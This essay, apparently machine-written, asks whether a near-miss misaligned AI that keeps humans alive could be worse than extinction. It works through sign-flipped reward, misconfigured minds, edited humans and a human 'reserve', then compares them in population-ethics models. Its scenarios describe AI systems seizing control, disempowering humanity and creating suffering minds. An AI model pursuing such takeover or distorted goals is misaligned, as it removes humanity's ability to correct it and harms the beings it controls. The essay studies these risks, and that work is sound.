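# When Surviving a Misaligned AI Would Be Worse Than Extinction: The Ethical Assumptions Behind the Judgment

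## The claim and the futures it compares

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence whose goals match what people want. This is difficult partly because nobody can write down human values in full. Developers instead train systems on a partial substitute, such as human raters' scores for sample answers, and hope that the goals a system learns will still be right in situations the raters never saw. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers intended. A misaligned chatbot may do no more than give a bad answer, but people fear that a far more capable system could act on the wrong goals with enough power to determine humanity's future, leaving nobody able to correct it.

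Most discussions of that fear focus on human extinction caused by an indifferent AI, one that does not care about humans and kills them as a side effect of pursuing something else. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that aims only to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything it can reach, including people, into material for them. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) noted that earlier writers had mostly treated extinction by an indifferent AI as the worst case.

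An AI's goals can also come close to human values but differ in a way that matters. Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering on the website Reducing Suffering, calls this a "near miss", meaning that the designers almost hit their target, not that harm was narrowly avoided. Humans or humanlike beings may well go on living after a near miss, because the AI cares about something like them, but the AI would choose their form or living conditions. This report calls such futures "distorted survival".

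The claim is that some near misses would be worse than an indifferent AI that kills everyone. A paperclip maximizer has no particular use for minds like ours, whereas an AI with nearly human values might create enormous numbers of them and get something wrong about their welfare. DiGiovanni argues in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, an introduction from the Center on Long-Term Risk, that most goals an AI could have are indifferent to suffering, so most alignment failures would not produce an AI that wants more of it. Training that almost succeeds, however, makes suffering highly relevant to the AI's decisions, and one further error could lead the AI to pursue suffering instead of avoiding it.

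### The benchmark

The usual standard of comparison comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry last revised in 2017. Yudkowsky defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an AI producing an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly and the universe being filled with paperclips. He coined the term while advising designers to stay well away from any system that could produce such an outcome, but the definition does not depend on that advice.

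In the extinction used as the benchmark, death comes quickly, so dying adds little suffering, and afterwards the universe holds nothing that can feel. A real indifferent AI could cause more suffering than that. Sotala and Gloor describe one that builds worker systems capable of pain because pain is the most efficient way to steer them, and another that runs simulations of people detailed enough to be conscious and then destroys them. LessWrong's *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* includes a similar possibility in a table of outcomes, where the AI wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilizations. By Yudkowsky's definition, that indifferent AI could be a hyperexistential catastrophe. The claim compares distorted survival only with quick, complete extinction, so it can be true even if many actual indifferent AIs would lead to worse outcomes than a given near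 miss.

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has a wiki entry called *Hellish existential catastrophe* that defines "hyperexistential" differently, as a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential and also creates negative value on an astronomical scale. This definition compares outcomes with zero value instead of with the paperclip universe, and it adds a requirement of size. One planet of wretched people, kept alive for a few centuries, might be worse than the paperclip universe but fall far short of astronomical scale. Yudkowsky's definition suits a ranking better because it needs only a comparison of two outcomes.

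Comparing outcomes requires some idea of welfare, which is how good or bad a life is for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of. The main candidates are pleasant experience, satisfied preferences and a list of objective goods.

Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk, or suffering risk, as the risk of an outcome with so much severe suffering that it would far exceed all the suffering on Earth to date. S-risks overlap only partly with hyperexistential risks. According to the LessWrong entry, all s-risks are arguably hyperexistential, but the reverse is doubtful. The first claim is too strong, because Sotala and Gloor count a future as an astronomical suffering outcome even if only a small fraction of its population suffers, provided the population is large enough. They point out that a classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might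 accept such a future for the sake of everyone else in it. A utilitarian who accepted it would not call it worse than extinction.

Disempowerment is the permanent loss of humanity's power to shape its own future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes it from extinction and from the permanent loss of civilization, arguing that a good outcome requires all of continued human existence, enough civilizational capacity and meaningful agency. People can lose their agency and keep the other two. Their material condition could then vary widely. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes people struggling to meet basic needs inside a wealthy economy that AI systems run for their own purposes, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes people who are safe and comfortable but have lost any sense of purpose.

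### Five test cases

Tomasik's starkest case is the **sign flip**. An AI has a perfect representation of human values, a function V that scores every possible world by how good humans would judge it, and its makers tell it to maximize V. A stray error, perhaps a cosmic ray striking a memory chip, puts a minus sign in front of V. The AI now minimizes V, spreading through the galaxies and filling them with torment. Tomasik calls this a toy example, since error-correcting memory would fix the cosmic ray's error, and worries slightly more about human slips. In 2016 a staff member of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a phishing email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". Neither a correct reply nor gibberish would have done any harm.

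*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a similar case in machine learning. OpenAI researchers were training a language model on human ratings when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the model kept writing fluently while training pushed it toward the lowest ratings. The raters had been told to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent.

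In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) deliberately reversed the preferences of two reward models, which score answers while another AI is in training. They gave the models further training on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, medicine or finance, with the labels swapped so that harmful advice counted as the better answer. Before this, one of the models had never preferred the harmful answer on the main test. Afterwards it did so in 86 to 97 percent of pairs from seven other fields, and it lost only about five points on a general benchmark. The reversal was far from total, since on eight open-ended questions, such as what one would do as ruler of the world, the same model preferred the harmful answer in only 17 percent of pairs after the medical training and 37 percent after the financial. Preferring bad advice is also far from minimizing everything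 people value.

The sign flip is worse than extinction as long as human values rank some outcome below extinction. An AI that minimizes V brings about whatever V scores lowest, so if nothing scored below extinction, the flipped AI would kill everyone. Sotala and Gloor argue by analogy that some outcomes do rank lower, since most people accept that a person can suffer a fate worse than death, such as prolonged torture with no chance of rescue, and a whole civilization could suffer one too.

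A near miss in alignment can lead to the worst outcome without reversing every human value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves this in several models. In the simplest, the world has a finite number of possible states, and human values give each state a score between 0 and 1. Training guarantees only that the AI's scores differ from the human ones on at most a fraction β of the states. The AI then optimizes the world with ever-growing power, until it is practically certain to bring about a state it scores highest. If humans give no state a score of 1, and β is large enough to allow a mistake about a single state (β ≥ 1/N, where N is the number of states), then some AI that meets this guarantee will drive the world to the state humans rate worst.

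The example is a railway junction with two switches and so four possible states. Humans score three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and give 0 to the fourth, in which two trains collide. An AI that agrees about the first three but gives the collision 1.0 is wrong about one state in four, and it will choose the collision. If humans rate some states as perfect, the AI has to be wrong about all of those as well, which leaves more room for harmless error. The theorem shows that such an AI can pass the check, but gives no reason to think that training would tend to produce one. "Worst" here means lowest on the human scale, so whether the worst state is extinction or something even worse remains an ethical question.

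**Misconfigured minds** is Tomasik's less extreme case. People ask an AI to fill all the space it can reach with as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it makes live with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Because the AI isn't aiming to make them suffer, Tomasik expects suffering to be vastly less dense than after a sign flip, though still spread across the cosmos. Sotala and Gloor call this type of failure "flawed realization", a term they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They think an AI following a slightly altered recipe for utopia could cause much more suffering than one whose goals were completely different from ours.

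Two further cases come from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in an entry titled *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* In **edited humans**, an AI develops drives a little like curiosity and a conservationist's wish to preserve, and observers are encouraged by how humane these seem. Once it has the power to get exactly what it wants, it keeps a version of humanity that it has altered to be more palatable to it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human conservationists, who might happily edit child-killing mosquitoes and agonizing parasites out of the nature they protect. Their point is that preferences interact, so an AI's other wishes would shape what it preserved when it acted on its wish to preserve humans.

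The **endless best day** comes from a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky. An AI acquires every human value except the taste for novelty and steers toward a future in which the same "best" day repeats forever. Cross and colleagues credit the essay with the idea that human value is "fragile", meaning that optimizing for a slightly altered version of it loses what mattered. How bad the repetition is depends a good deal on whether people remember the earlier rounds, and the scenario allows either.

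The supplement lists other distorted forms of survival. For example, an AI might hold humanity to the moral outlook of the 2020s forever, or it might grant wishes without safeguards, so that humanity ends the first time someone wishes for it.

The last case, the **reserve**, comes from *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay by Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future. A misaligned AI takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but it conserves *Homo sapiens* as humans have conserved giant pandas. Forethought uses the case to show that an existential catastrophe, the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, need not involve extinction. Classing both the reserve and extinction as existential catastrophes does not rank them. "Almost no value" describes the whole future compared with what humanity might have achieved,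 so the people inside the reserve could still be quite happy. LessWrong's table includes a similar case, in which the AI keeps humans as "pets" and limits their growth without causing immense suffering.

### Worse is not the same as likelier

A ranking compares how good or bad outcomes would be if they happened, regardless of how likely they are, and several of the writers who describe the worst futures consider them improbable. Yudkowsky calls hyperexistential catastrophes a narrow target, because most simple goals would lead an AI only to kill us, while a fate worse than death requires an AI that picks out particular, very bad outcomes. DiGiovanni judges the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their examples are not predictions. In discussing the endless best day, they add that engineers skilled enough to instil everything except novelty would almost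 surely be skilled enough to keep the AI from acting before their work was finished.

Tomasik goes further and doubts that near-miss AIs carry more total suffering risk than paperclip maximizers or fully aligned AIs. One reason is that an AI with a misconfigured mind might share enough human values to avoid creating the very worst agony, such as physical torture, whereas a paperclip maximizer would simulate people and animals in unbearable pain if the computation helped it make paperclips. Another is that a near-miss AI might get the human understanding of sentience wrong and create far fewer feeling beings than a human-aligned AI would. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer, unlike Tomasik's, leaves a universe without feeling, so someone could share these doubts and still hold that misconfigured minds are worse than clean extinction. Tomasik makes an exception for the sign flip and more realistic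 errors like it, which could be devastating enough to make near misses especially dangerous even at low probability, but has no firm opinion on whether they do.

### What the ranking turns on

For most of these futures the comparison with clean extinction depends on four ethical premises.

The point at which a life stops being worth living matters most obviously for misconfigured minds. Severe depression makes a life worse, but saying that it would have been better for the person never to have lived requires a further judgment. Edited humans raise the same problem in a stranger form, since the AI may have altered them to be content. If some lives go well and others terribly, whether that future is worse than extinction depends on how we weigh suffering against flourishing.

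Whether a distorted survival is worse than extinction depends partly on how bad extinction is. If the end of humanity is a loss beyond the deaths it involves, survival would have to be even worse to be the worse outcome, unless it also destroys what makes the end of humanity a further loss. Survival in the reserve might do that.

The remaining premise concerns whether losing control of one's life is a harm in itself, however the life feels. Humanity is disempowered in all five cases. Someone who counts only experience will easily rank a pleasant reserve above extinction, but someone who thinks permanent captivity wrongs even a contented captive could rank extinction higher.

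## How the comparison is calculated

The four premises affect one another, so each one's effect is easiest to see in a single calculation. The illustrative model below combines standard parts of population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. No philosopher defends it in exactly this form, and the welfare figures are invented.

The two futures share the same history until the AI takes control. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, assesses the value of survival in the same way, by comparing worlds that have the same past but differ in whether humanity dies out by some date. Mogensen also counts every being whose interests matter morally, human or not. Besides keeping humans, a near-miss AI might keep animals or build digital minds, and their lives belong in the sum too.

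A life with lifetime welfare **w** counts for w − c, where **c** is the neutral level, the lifetime welfare at which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse. In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley describes a family of such "critical-level" views, on which an extra life improves a population only if its welfare exceeds a fixed level. Philosophers disagree about where c lies.

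The suffering weight, **k**, applies to lives below c. Such a life counts for k × (w − c), so with k = 2 a shortfall of 3 counts as 6. When k is 1, shortfalls get no extra weight.

The last two terms cover things other than welfare. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that almost all work in the field describes an outcome only by who exists and how well their lives go, assuming that all other values stay the same. That assumption does not hold when comparing extinction with permanent captivity. The agency loss, **a**, is what the world loses for each person who has no control over their future, beyond any effect on that person's welfare. Misery in captivity already lowers w, so including it in a would count it twice. **D** is whatever is bad about extinction that distorted survival does not share. It may include the years that a quick death takes from people already alive, but it excludes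 the flourishing future that an aligned AI might have brought, because that future is lost in both outcomes.

Distorted survival is worse than extinction when

Σ v(w) − aN < −D

where N is the number of lives, and v(w) is w − c for a life at or above c and k(w − c) for a life below it. Clean extinction adds no lives, so −D is all there is on its side.

A welfare level of 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Setting c, a and D to 0 and k to 1 gives the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if its total welfare is greater. Greaves points out that this view makes sense only relative to a zero point, which its supporters usually set at the level where life becomes worth living.

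### A worked example

In a hypothetical case of misconfigured minds, an AI creates ten billion people. Nine billion have a lifetime welfare of +5, and one billion, who have a severe, permanent mental illness, have −20. On the total view, the good lives add 45 billion and the bad ones subtract 20 billion, which leaves +25 billion, so survival is better than extinction.

Changing a single premise can reverse this ranking. Raising c by one unit subtracts one unit for each of the ten billion people, so survival becomes worse than extinction when c exceeds 2.5. The weight k multiplies only the 20 billion of shortfall, so it must exceed 2.25 for the weighted shortfall to outweigh the 45 billion. The agency loss, like c, applies to everyone, so it reverses the ranking when it exceeds 2.5.

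Smaller changes can do the same in combination. The sums below are in billions, and any premise not listed keeps its starting value.

| Premises | Sum | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0, k = 1, a = 0, D = 0 | +25 | survival |
| c = 2 | +5 | survival |
| k = 1.5 | +15 | survival |
| c = 2, k = 1.5 | −6 | extinction |
| c = 1, k = 1.5, a = 0.5 | −0.5 | extinction |
| c = 2, k = 1.5, D = 7 | −6, against −7 for extinction | survival |

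Raising c to 2 takes 20 billion off the sum and raising k to 1.5 takes off 10 billion, but making both changes takes off 31 billion and leaves −6 billion. The extra 1 billion comes from k multiplying a larger shortfall, because the higher c deepens each bad life's shortfall from 20 to 22. With c = 1, k = 1.5 and a = 0.5, this future is worse than extinction, although any two of these changes would still leave survival ahead. Someone could hold all three of these fairly mild views without noticing that together they lead to this judgment.

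A large enough D restores the first ranking. With c = 2 and k = 1.5, D has to exceed 6 billion, the amount that two billion of the good lives contribute at that neutral level. But the other terms grow with the population, while D may stay fixed. The same premises give an average of −0.6 per person, so a fixed D of 100 billion would keep survival ahead only until the population passed about 167 billion. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, cite an estimate by Bostrom that an interstellar civilization could support perhaps 10⁵² simulated lives of a hundred years each. On that scale, a fixed D of any ordinary size would make no difference, and the ranking would depend on whether the average life contributed a positive or negative amount.

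When k is 1, a and c have exactly the same effect on the sum. Two people could therefore agree that extinction is better than this future for different reasons. One might think that a life at +5 is barely good enough to be worth adding, while the other might think that captivity wrongs people however well they feel. When k is above 1, the effects of a and c differ slightly, because k multiplies the shortfall below c but not a.

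Which premise matters also depends on the case. If everyone in the reserve has a welfare of +5 and c is no higher than 5, nobody falls short of c, so the suffering weight has no effect and the ranking depends mostly on a. If a sign flip leaves ten billion people at −100 each, survival can be better than extinction only if D is above 1,000 billion, for any c of zero or more, k of 1 or more, and positive a.

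### What a sum allows

If welfare is added up, enough small goods can outweigh almost any harm. On the total view, slightly more than 200 billion lives at +0.1 would outweigh the billion people at −20. Greaves states the general result, known as the Repugnant Conclusion, as the claim that for any state of affairs, there is a better one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. Nebel, in *Totalism without Repugnance*, gives an example close to some near misses. The total view seems to imply that it would be better to replace ten billion flourishing humans with a much larger number of very simple creatures whose short lives contain only mild pleasures. By this standard, an AI that filled the galaxy with such creatures would have produced a very good outcome.

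A positive c blocks this result. With c = 0.2, each life at +0.1 lowers the sum by 0.1. But good lives can then lower a future's score. With c = 2, a future of 100 billion people at +1 scores −100 billion, whereas a future of one billion people at −20 scores −22 billion. The model would rank the first future below both the second and extinction. Greaves calls the general form of this the Sadistic Conclusion, and describes a dilemma for critical-level views. If the level is low, something close to the Repugnant Conclusion returns, and if it is high, the Sadistic Conclusion becomes harder to accept. People who find either conclusion absurd have a reason to distrust the model's results for very large futures, where both have the most effect.

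### Measuring and adding welfare

The model assumes that welfare can be measured and added up. *The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel 2023) examines what this would take. A scale that only ranks lives from worse to better is too weak for any sum. A scale like Celsius also fixes how large the differences are, but its zero is arbitrary. Adding the temperatures of two glasses of water at 2°C gives only the sum of their distances from freezing point, not a total temperature of 4°C. Adding grams does make sense, because mass has a natural zero.

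A scale with an arbitrary zero, like Celsius, would be enough for the model if it allowed comparisons between people, because the model adds distances from c. Adding 10 to every figure in the example, including c, turns +5, −20 and 0 into 15, −10 and 10, and the sum is still +25 billion. Moving c alone changes the sum, so the choice of c needs a justification. If both outcomes contained the same number of people and k were 1, c would cancel out. But survival contains ten billion extra lives and extinction none, so a small error in c is multiplied by ten billion. Nebel discusses several candidates for a natural zero of welfare, and warns that each rests on contentious assumptions and that they may not all coincide.

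Nebel also doubts that a sum of welfare exists. Adding the lengths of two rods gives their length when laid end to end, and adding welfare would need some comparable way of combining lives. Nebel considers several, including imagining whole lives lived one after another, and finds that all of them depend on controversial assumptions about what is good. This is a more serious problem for the total view than for the model, which needs only the distances from c. But an ethical argument about which lives are worth adding then has to determine where c lies, because measurement alone cannot.

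The suffering weight, k, also needs a common scale. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord objects that there is no obvious natural unit for comparing suffering with happiness, so it is unclear what it means for a unit of one to matter more than a unit of the other. If the unit were moral importance, k would equal 1 by definition. Ord concludes that the only coherent option is to measure both by how much they contribute to a person's welfare, as the model does.

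It also applies k to whole lives, not to the suffering within them. Anything that raises a person's lifetime welfare therefore raises the sum, even if it involves some pain. The drawback is that a terrible year gets no extra weight if the rest of the life makes up for it, so someone who was tortured but has a lifetime total of +5 counts the same as someone whose life was always pleasant and also totals +5.

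Counting by lives is a problem if an AI changes how long people live. With c = 2, ten lives of 80 years at +1 each score −10, while one life of 800 years at +10 scores +8, although both cases contain 800 years and a total welfare of +10. The sum for the endless best day likewise depends on whether the same people live through all the repetitions or each day's inhabitants count as new people.

### Whether other lives in the universe matter

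The model is additive in Tarsney and Thomas's sense. It transforms each individual's welfare by a fixed rule and adds up the results, so each life counts independently of the others. The rule is a line that is steeper below c when k is above 1, which makes the model a form of what they call prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. The model cannot represent lexical threshold views, on which nothing can compensate for some suffering, with any finite k.

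Additive views are separable, which means that we can compare two outcomes while ignoring the people they have in common. The model can therefore leave out everyone who lived before the AI took over. Average utilitarianism is not separable, because it equates the value of a world with the average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives in it.

Under average utilitarianism, the comparison depends heavily on how well past people lived. Extinction leaves the average welfare of all lives unchanged, and survival raises it only if the new lives are above that average. The ten billion people in the example have an average welfare of 2.5, so their existence would make the world better if everyone else who ever lived averaged 1, and worse if everyone else averaged 4. Average utilitarianism therefore ranks survival against extinction as the model does with k = 1 and no a or D, but with c set to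 the average welfare of all other lives.

Tarsney and Thomas prove a more general result for comparisons between any two populations. They call the lives that would exist either way the background population. If it is large enough, average utilitarianism ranks the two populations as a critical-level view would with c equal to the background's average. For example, compare the ten billion people averaging 2.5 with a distorted future of only one billion people at +5. The smaller future has the higher average on its own. But if the background averages 0, then by their formula the larger future has the higher overall average once there are more than 1.25 billion background lives.

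The real background population is far larger than that. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that one in ten died each year, which gives at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates gives 5 × 10²⁰. When they discount mammals for their short lives and small brains, the mammal figure is still about 10¹³, roughly a thousand times the present human population.

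The quality of those lives is much less certain. If most belonged to small animals that died young, Tarsney and Thomas expect the average to be close to zero and possibly negative. The average view would then, strangely, favour some distorted futures over extinction. If past lives averaged −0.5, keeping ten billion people at −0.2 would be better than letting humanity end, although every one of their lives would be bad. But if advanced alien civilizations make up most of the background population, the average could be almost anything. If aliens averaged +50, having humans with splendid lives at +40 would be worse than having no humans.

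This dependence on distant lives is one of the main reasons for rejecting the average view. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, because the value of a new life would depend partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, raise a version of the objection against a proposal to average each generation separately and add the averages together. That proposal removes the Egyptians from the calculation, but the value of adding a life still depends on other people who seem irrelevant. In the example, the proposal makes survival better than extinction by 2.5, but it counts adding one more person at +1 as a loss because that person lowers the generation's average.

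*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) gives another argument for additive views, starting with a case involving two people. Ann has a welfare of 1 in one state of the world and does not exist in the other, whichever option is chosen. Bob exists in both. The first option gives Bob 1 in the state with Ann and 7 in the state without her, and the second gives him 9 and 1. If the states are equally likely, Bob has better prospects under the second option, and Ann is unaffected. But the expected average is 4 under the first option and 3 under the second, so average utilitarianism recommends the option that is worse for the only person affected. Adding welfare instead of averaging it favors the second option, since the expected totals are 4.5 and 5.5.

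An averagist might answer the Egyptology objection by counting only lives that the choice can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the appealing idea of making the world as a whole better. They also show that two people, A and B, could then frustrate each other despite sharing the same theory and information. A can create either one life at 0, which ends before B acts, or one life at −1, which begins when B acts. B can then create three lives at 5 or one at 6. B will create three only if the life at −1 exists, because three good lives then raise the average more than one does. A therefore creates the life at −1 to get an overall average of 3.5 instead of 3. Both would have preferred the life at 0 followed by three at 5.

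Excluding the past also causes a problem in the comparison with clean extinction. If only lives that begin after the AI takes over count, extinction leaves no lives to average. Tarsney and Thomas exclude empty worlds from their analysis for this reason. An averagist who wants to say that some distorted survival is worse than extinction has to count at least some earlier lives.

The size of the background also affects how much is at stake. Greaves and Ord contrast the total view, on which the continuation of humanity is extremely important, with the average view, which is relatively indifferent to it. Tarsney and Thomas find that this contrast depends on leaving out the background. They imagine a present generation of 10¹⁰ people with welfare 1 and a possible future population of 10¹⁷ with welfare 2. With no background, average utilitarianism would have the present generation give up 2 percent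 of its welfare to cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. With 10¹³ background lives averaging 0, the same sacrifice is worth making for a cut of about five in a million. With 10²⁰, it is worth making for a cut of one in a billion, which is almost exactly what the critical-level view recommends. Tarsney and Thomas add that most of this holds in reverse when the future lives would be below average. With a large enough background, even an averagist would therefore regard a below-average distorted survival as a disaster that grows with its population.

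Any D has to be on the same scale as the rest of the sum. If 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past lives averaged 3, the ten billion people in the example would lower the overall average by about eight billionths of a unit. An averagist who thinks extinction is bad in itself would have to measure that badness in the same units, and even a tiny amount could decide the ranking.

Small effects on the average also cause trouble when the averagist is uncertain whether other people exist. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* explains that someone who maximizes expected average welfare can end up guided mainly by the tiny chance that nobody else does. If only one person exists, giving them an extra unit of welfare raises the average by a whole unit. With a background population of 6.6 × 10¹⁷, giving a unit to each of ten billion people raises it by about 0.000000015. A one-in-ten-million chance of being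 alone would therefore be enough to favour taking one unit for oneself over giving one to each of the ten billion.

Other ways of rejecting additivity often lead back to something like the model. Tarsney and Thomas show that views on which extra lives count for less as the population grows also converge with a critical-level view when the background population is large. Several egalitarian views converge with prioritarian ones, though their weighting depends on how welfare is distributed across the background population. All of these views still require us to determine which lives fall below the neutral level, and by how much.

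## Where a life stops being worth living

The neutral level c is hard to argue about, partly because "worth living" can mean different things. A life can be worth continuing for the person living it. It can be good enough for a person to justify bringing them into existence. Or adding it can make the world better. The same level of welfare might meet some of these standards but not others. Someone kept in the reserve could reasonably want to go on living, even though the world would be better if the AI bred no more people there.

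### Continuing, starting and adding

The philosopher John Broome judges whether a life is worth continuing by comparing a longer life with a shorter one, not with never existing. As Cullity explains in *Weighing Lives*, a review of Broome's book of that name, the threshold is the level of welfare at which it is neither better nor worse for a person to go on living. Broome calls that level zero, and a whole life spent there has a lifetime welfare of zero. Bykvist (2007), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, thinks Broome is right to avoid a comparison with never existing, because someone who never exists has no welfare, not even zero.

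People can still disagree about where zero falls. *The Neutrality of Life* quotes Thomas Nagel's view that experience itself has a positive weight, so that life can be worth living even when its bad elements outweigh its good ones. If Nagel is right, more of the misconfigured minds have lives worth continuing than a tally of their good and bad experiences would suggest.

David Benatar argues that the bar for starting a life is higher than the bar for continuing one. In a passage that Bayne (2010) quotes in *In Defence of Genethical Parity*, Benatar observes that most people think life without a limb is well worth continuing, but most of them also think it better not to create somebody who will lack a limb. We need a stronger justification for ending a life than for not starting one.

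Bayne thinks the same bar applies to starting a life and to continuing one, and that a life clears it if its goods are likely to outweigh its harms. Those who want a higher bar for starting a life have trouble saying where it lies. Some have proposed a normal opportunity for a good life, or freedom from disease and injury, but either would imply that a large share of the world's children should never have been born. Bayne also suspects that people confuse the judgment that a child's life is not worth starting with the judgment that the parents should have had a better-off child instead. People may judge the missing-limb example differently if they imagine a world in which everyone lacks a limb. An AI that edited all of humanity in the same way would create such a world, with no unedited people left for comparison.

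Benatar's own standard for starting a life is so high that no real life meets it. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, Benatar bases this on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. Pain is bad and pleasure is good, but the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has the advantage of avoiding pain, while existing has no advantage over never existing, because someone who never exists isn't deprived of pleasure. Benatar argues that the asymmetry explains several common judgments, for example that we are sad about distant people who suffer but do not mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

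On this view every future that contains new people harms them, including the one a perfectly aligned AI would bring about, so a near miss is not special in this respect. The view is also very hard to accept. David Boonin tests it with a child who will have a million units of pleasure and a hundred units of pain. Benatar replies that this child is lucky compared with other children but is still harmed by coming into existence. Benatar does think that some existing lives are worth continuing, which would count against killing everyone alive today. But McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett argue in *Better No Longer to Be* that anyone who accepts Benatar's premises must also accept that suicide is preferable to continued existence.

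David Heyd takes the opposite extreme, holding that coming into existence can neither harm nor benefit anyone. On this view, an AI that created minds in constant agony would not harm them by creating them. Bayne objects that most people would say a parent acts wrongly by knowingly creating a child whose short life will be almost unremitting pain, and that part of the reason is how the child's life goes.

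### People alive today and people the AI creates

The people alive when an AI takes over exist in both the survival and extinction futures, and clean extinction only shortens their lives. A critical-level view subtracts the critical level c once for each of them in either future, so c cancels out and only the welfare of their extra years remains. Survival is better for them if those years are above the level at which life is worth continuing. A person whom the AI creates, or who is born in the reserve, exists only in the survival future, so the comparison includes the welfare of their whole life, minus c.

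Suppose an AI keeps a billion living people in a reserve where each year adds 0.05 to a person's lifetime welfare. They have 40 years left on average, so each gains 2, and together they add 2 billion to the sum whatever the critical level c is. People born in the reserve live for 80 years and reach a lifetime welfare of 4. If c is 5, each of them subtracts 1 from the sum. Two generations of a billion people cancel out the survivors' gain, and a third makes the reserve worse than extinction, although life there never got worse. If the AI had let nobody have children, the reserve would have stayed better than extinction.

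This calculation assumes that k is 1. With a higher k, extra years count for more if they go to people whose lifetime welfare is still below c, so c matters slightly for living people too. The calculation also assumes that lifetime welfare is the sum of each year's welfare, which Cullity doubts. Nelson Mandela's years in prison were bad, but Cullity thinks his life as a whole was better for having triumphed over them. People in permanent captivity would have nothing comparable to look forward to. If the shape of a life matters, their remaining years might spoil lives that had been going well, even if each of those years was mildly pleasant.

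### Why the level might be above zero

Three economists, Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, recommended a level above zero in order to avoid Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which the total view implies because it sets c at zero. The value of a population on their view is

V = Σ(w − c)

which is the last section's model with k at 1 and the agency loss and D at zero. Only lives above c can then add up to something better than a population of wonderful lives, and the higher c is, the less repugnant that seems.

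Broome has two other reasons for a level above zero. One is that a life at zero is very poor, since continuing it is no better than dying. It is "perhaps as bad as life in a coma", and Broome finds it plausible that a whole life like that would be better never started. Bykvist asks what makes such a life bad. It cannot be bad for the person, because then it would be below zero and dying would be better. Broome suggests elsewhere that a life in a coma is bad because it is meaningless, but in Broome's theory only people's welfare and its distribution count, and knowing these does not tell us whether a life has meaning. Someone could spend a whole life at zero while pursuing something worthwhile, if fatigue exactly offset the pleasure of each success. Broome's argument works only for someone who thinks meaning matters apart from welfare. Such a person might well think the endless best day is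 a future better never started.

The other reason is that a positive c favours longer lives. If one person lives for four periods at a welfare of 1 in each, the score is 4 − c. If two people live for two periods each at the same welfare, it is 4 − 2c. This fits the common judgment that a couple should save their child's life rather than let the child die and have another. Bykvist answers that this judgment depends on the existing child having something to lose and on parents' duties to their children. A positive c reflects neither, since it ranks the longer life higher even if nobody involved exists yet.

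### What a positive level costs

The table compares two futures with extinction, leaving out the agency loss and any special badness of extinction.

| Future | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean extinction | 0 | 0 |
| 10 billion people at +1 | +10 billion | −10 billion |
| 100 million people at −20 | −2 billion | −2.2 billion |

When c is 2, the ten billion mildly good lives score below both extinction and the 100 million people in misery. This is the Sadistic Conclusion again, which Arrhenius (2000) raised as an objection to such views. They imply that any population of awful lives is better than some larger population of lives that are good for the people living them. The two populated futures in the table tie when c is about 1.21. When c is between 1 and 1.21, the ten billion mildly good lives are worse than extinction but still better than the misery.

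Bykvist thinks this consequence is too bad to accept, and would instead set c at zero and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. He notes that Broome distrusts our intuitions against that conclusion because people have a poor grasp of very large numbers.

Setting c at 2 implies that even if only one person existed, with a life at +1 that was good for them, it would have been better if nobody had existed. This is easier to believe of Broome's life at zero than of a life that the person has reason to be glad of. Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is a reason to prefer one populated world to another, but it seems a weak reason to prefer an empty world to one in which everybody's life is good for them. Someone who rejects that preference cannot use a high c to show that a mildly good distorted survival is worse than extinction.

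Thornley raises a problem for any single level c. Some pair of lives must fall on opposite sides of c even though they differ only by a gumdrop's worth of pleasure and a hangnail's worth of pain. Enough of the slightly better lives would be better than any population of wonderful lives, while enough of the slightly worse ones would be worse than any population of awful lives. In a near miss that fills galaxies with minds, a tiny error in the AI's idea of a good life could therefore turn one of the best possible futures into one of the worst.

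### When neither outcome is better

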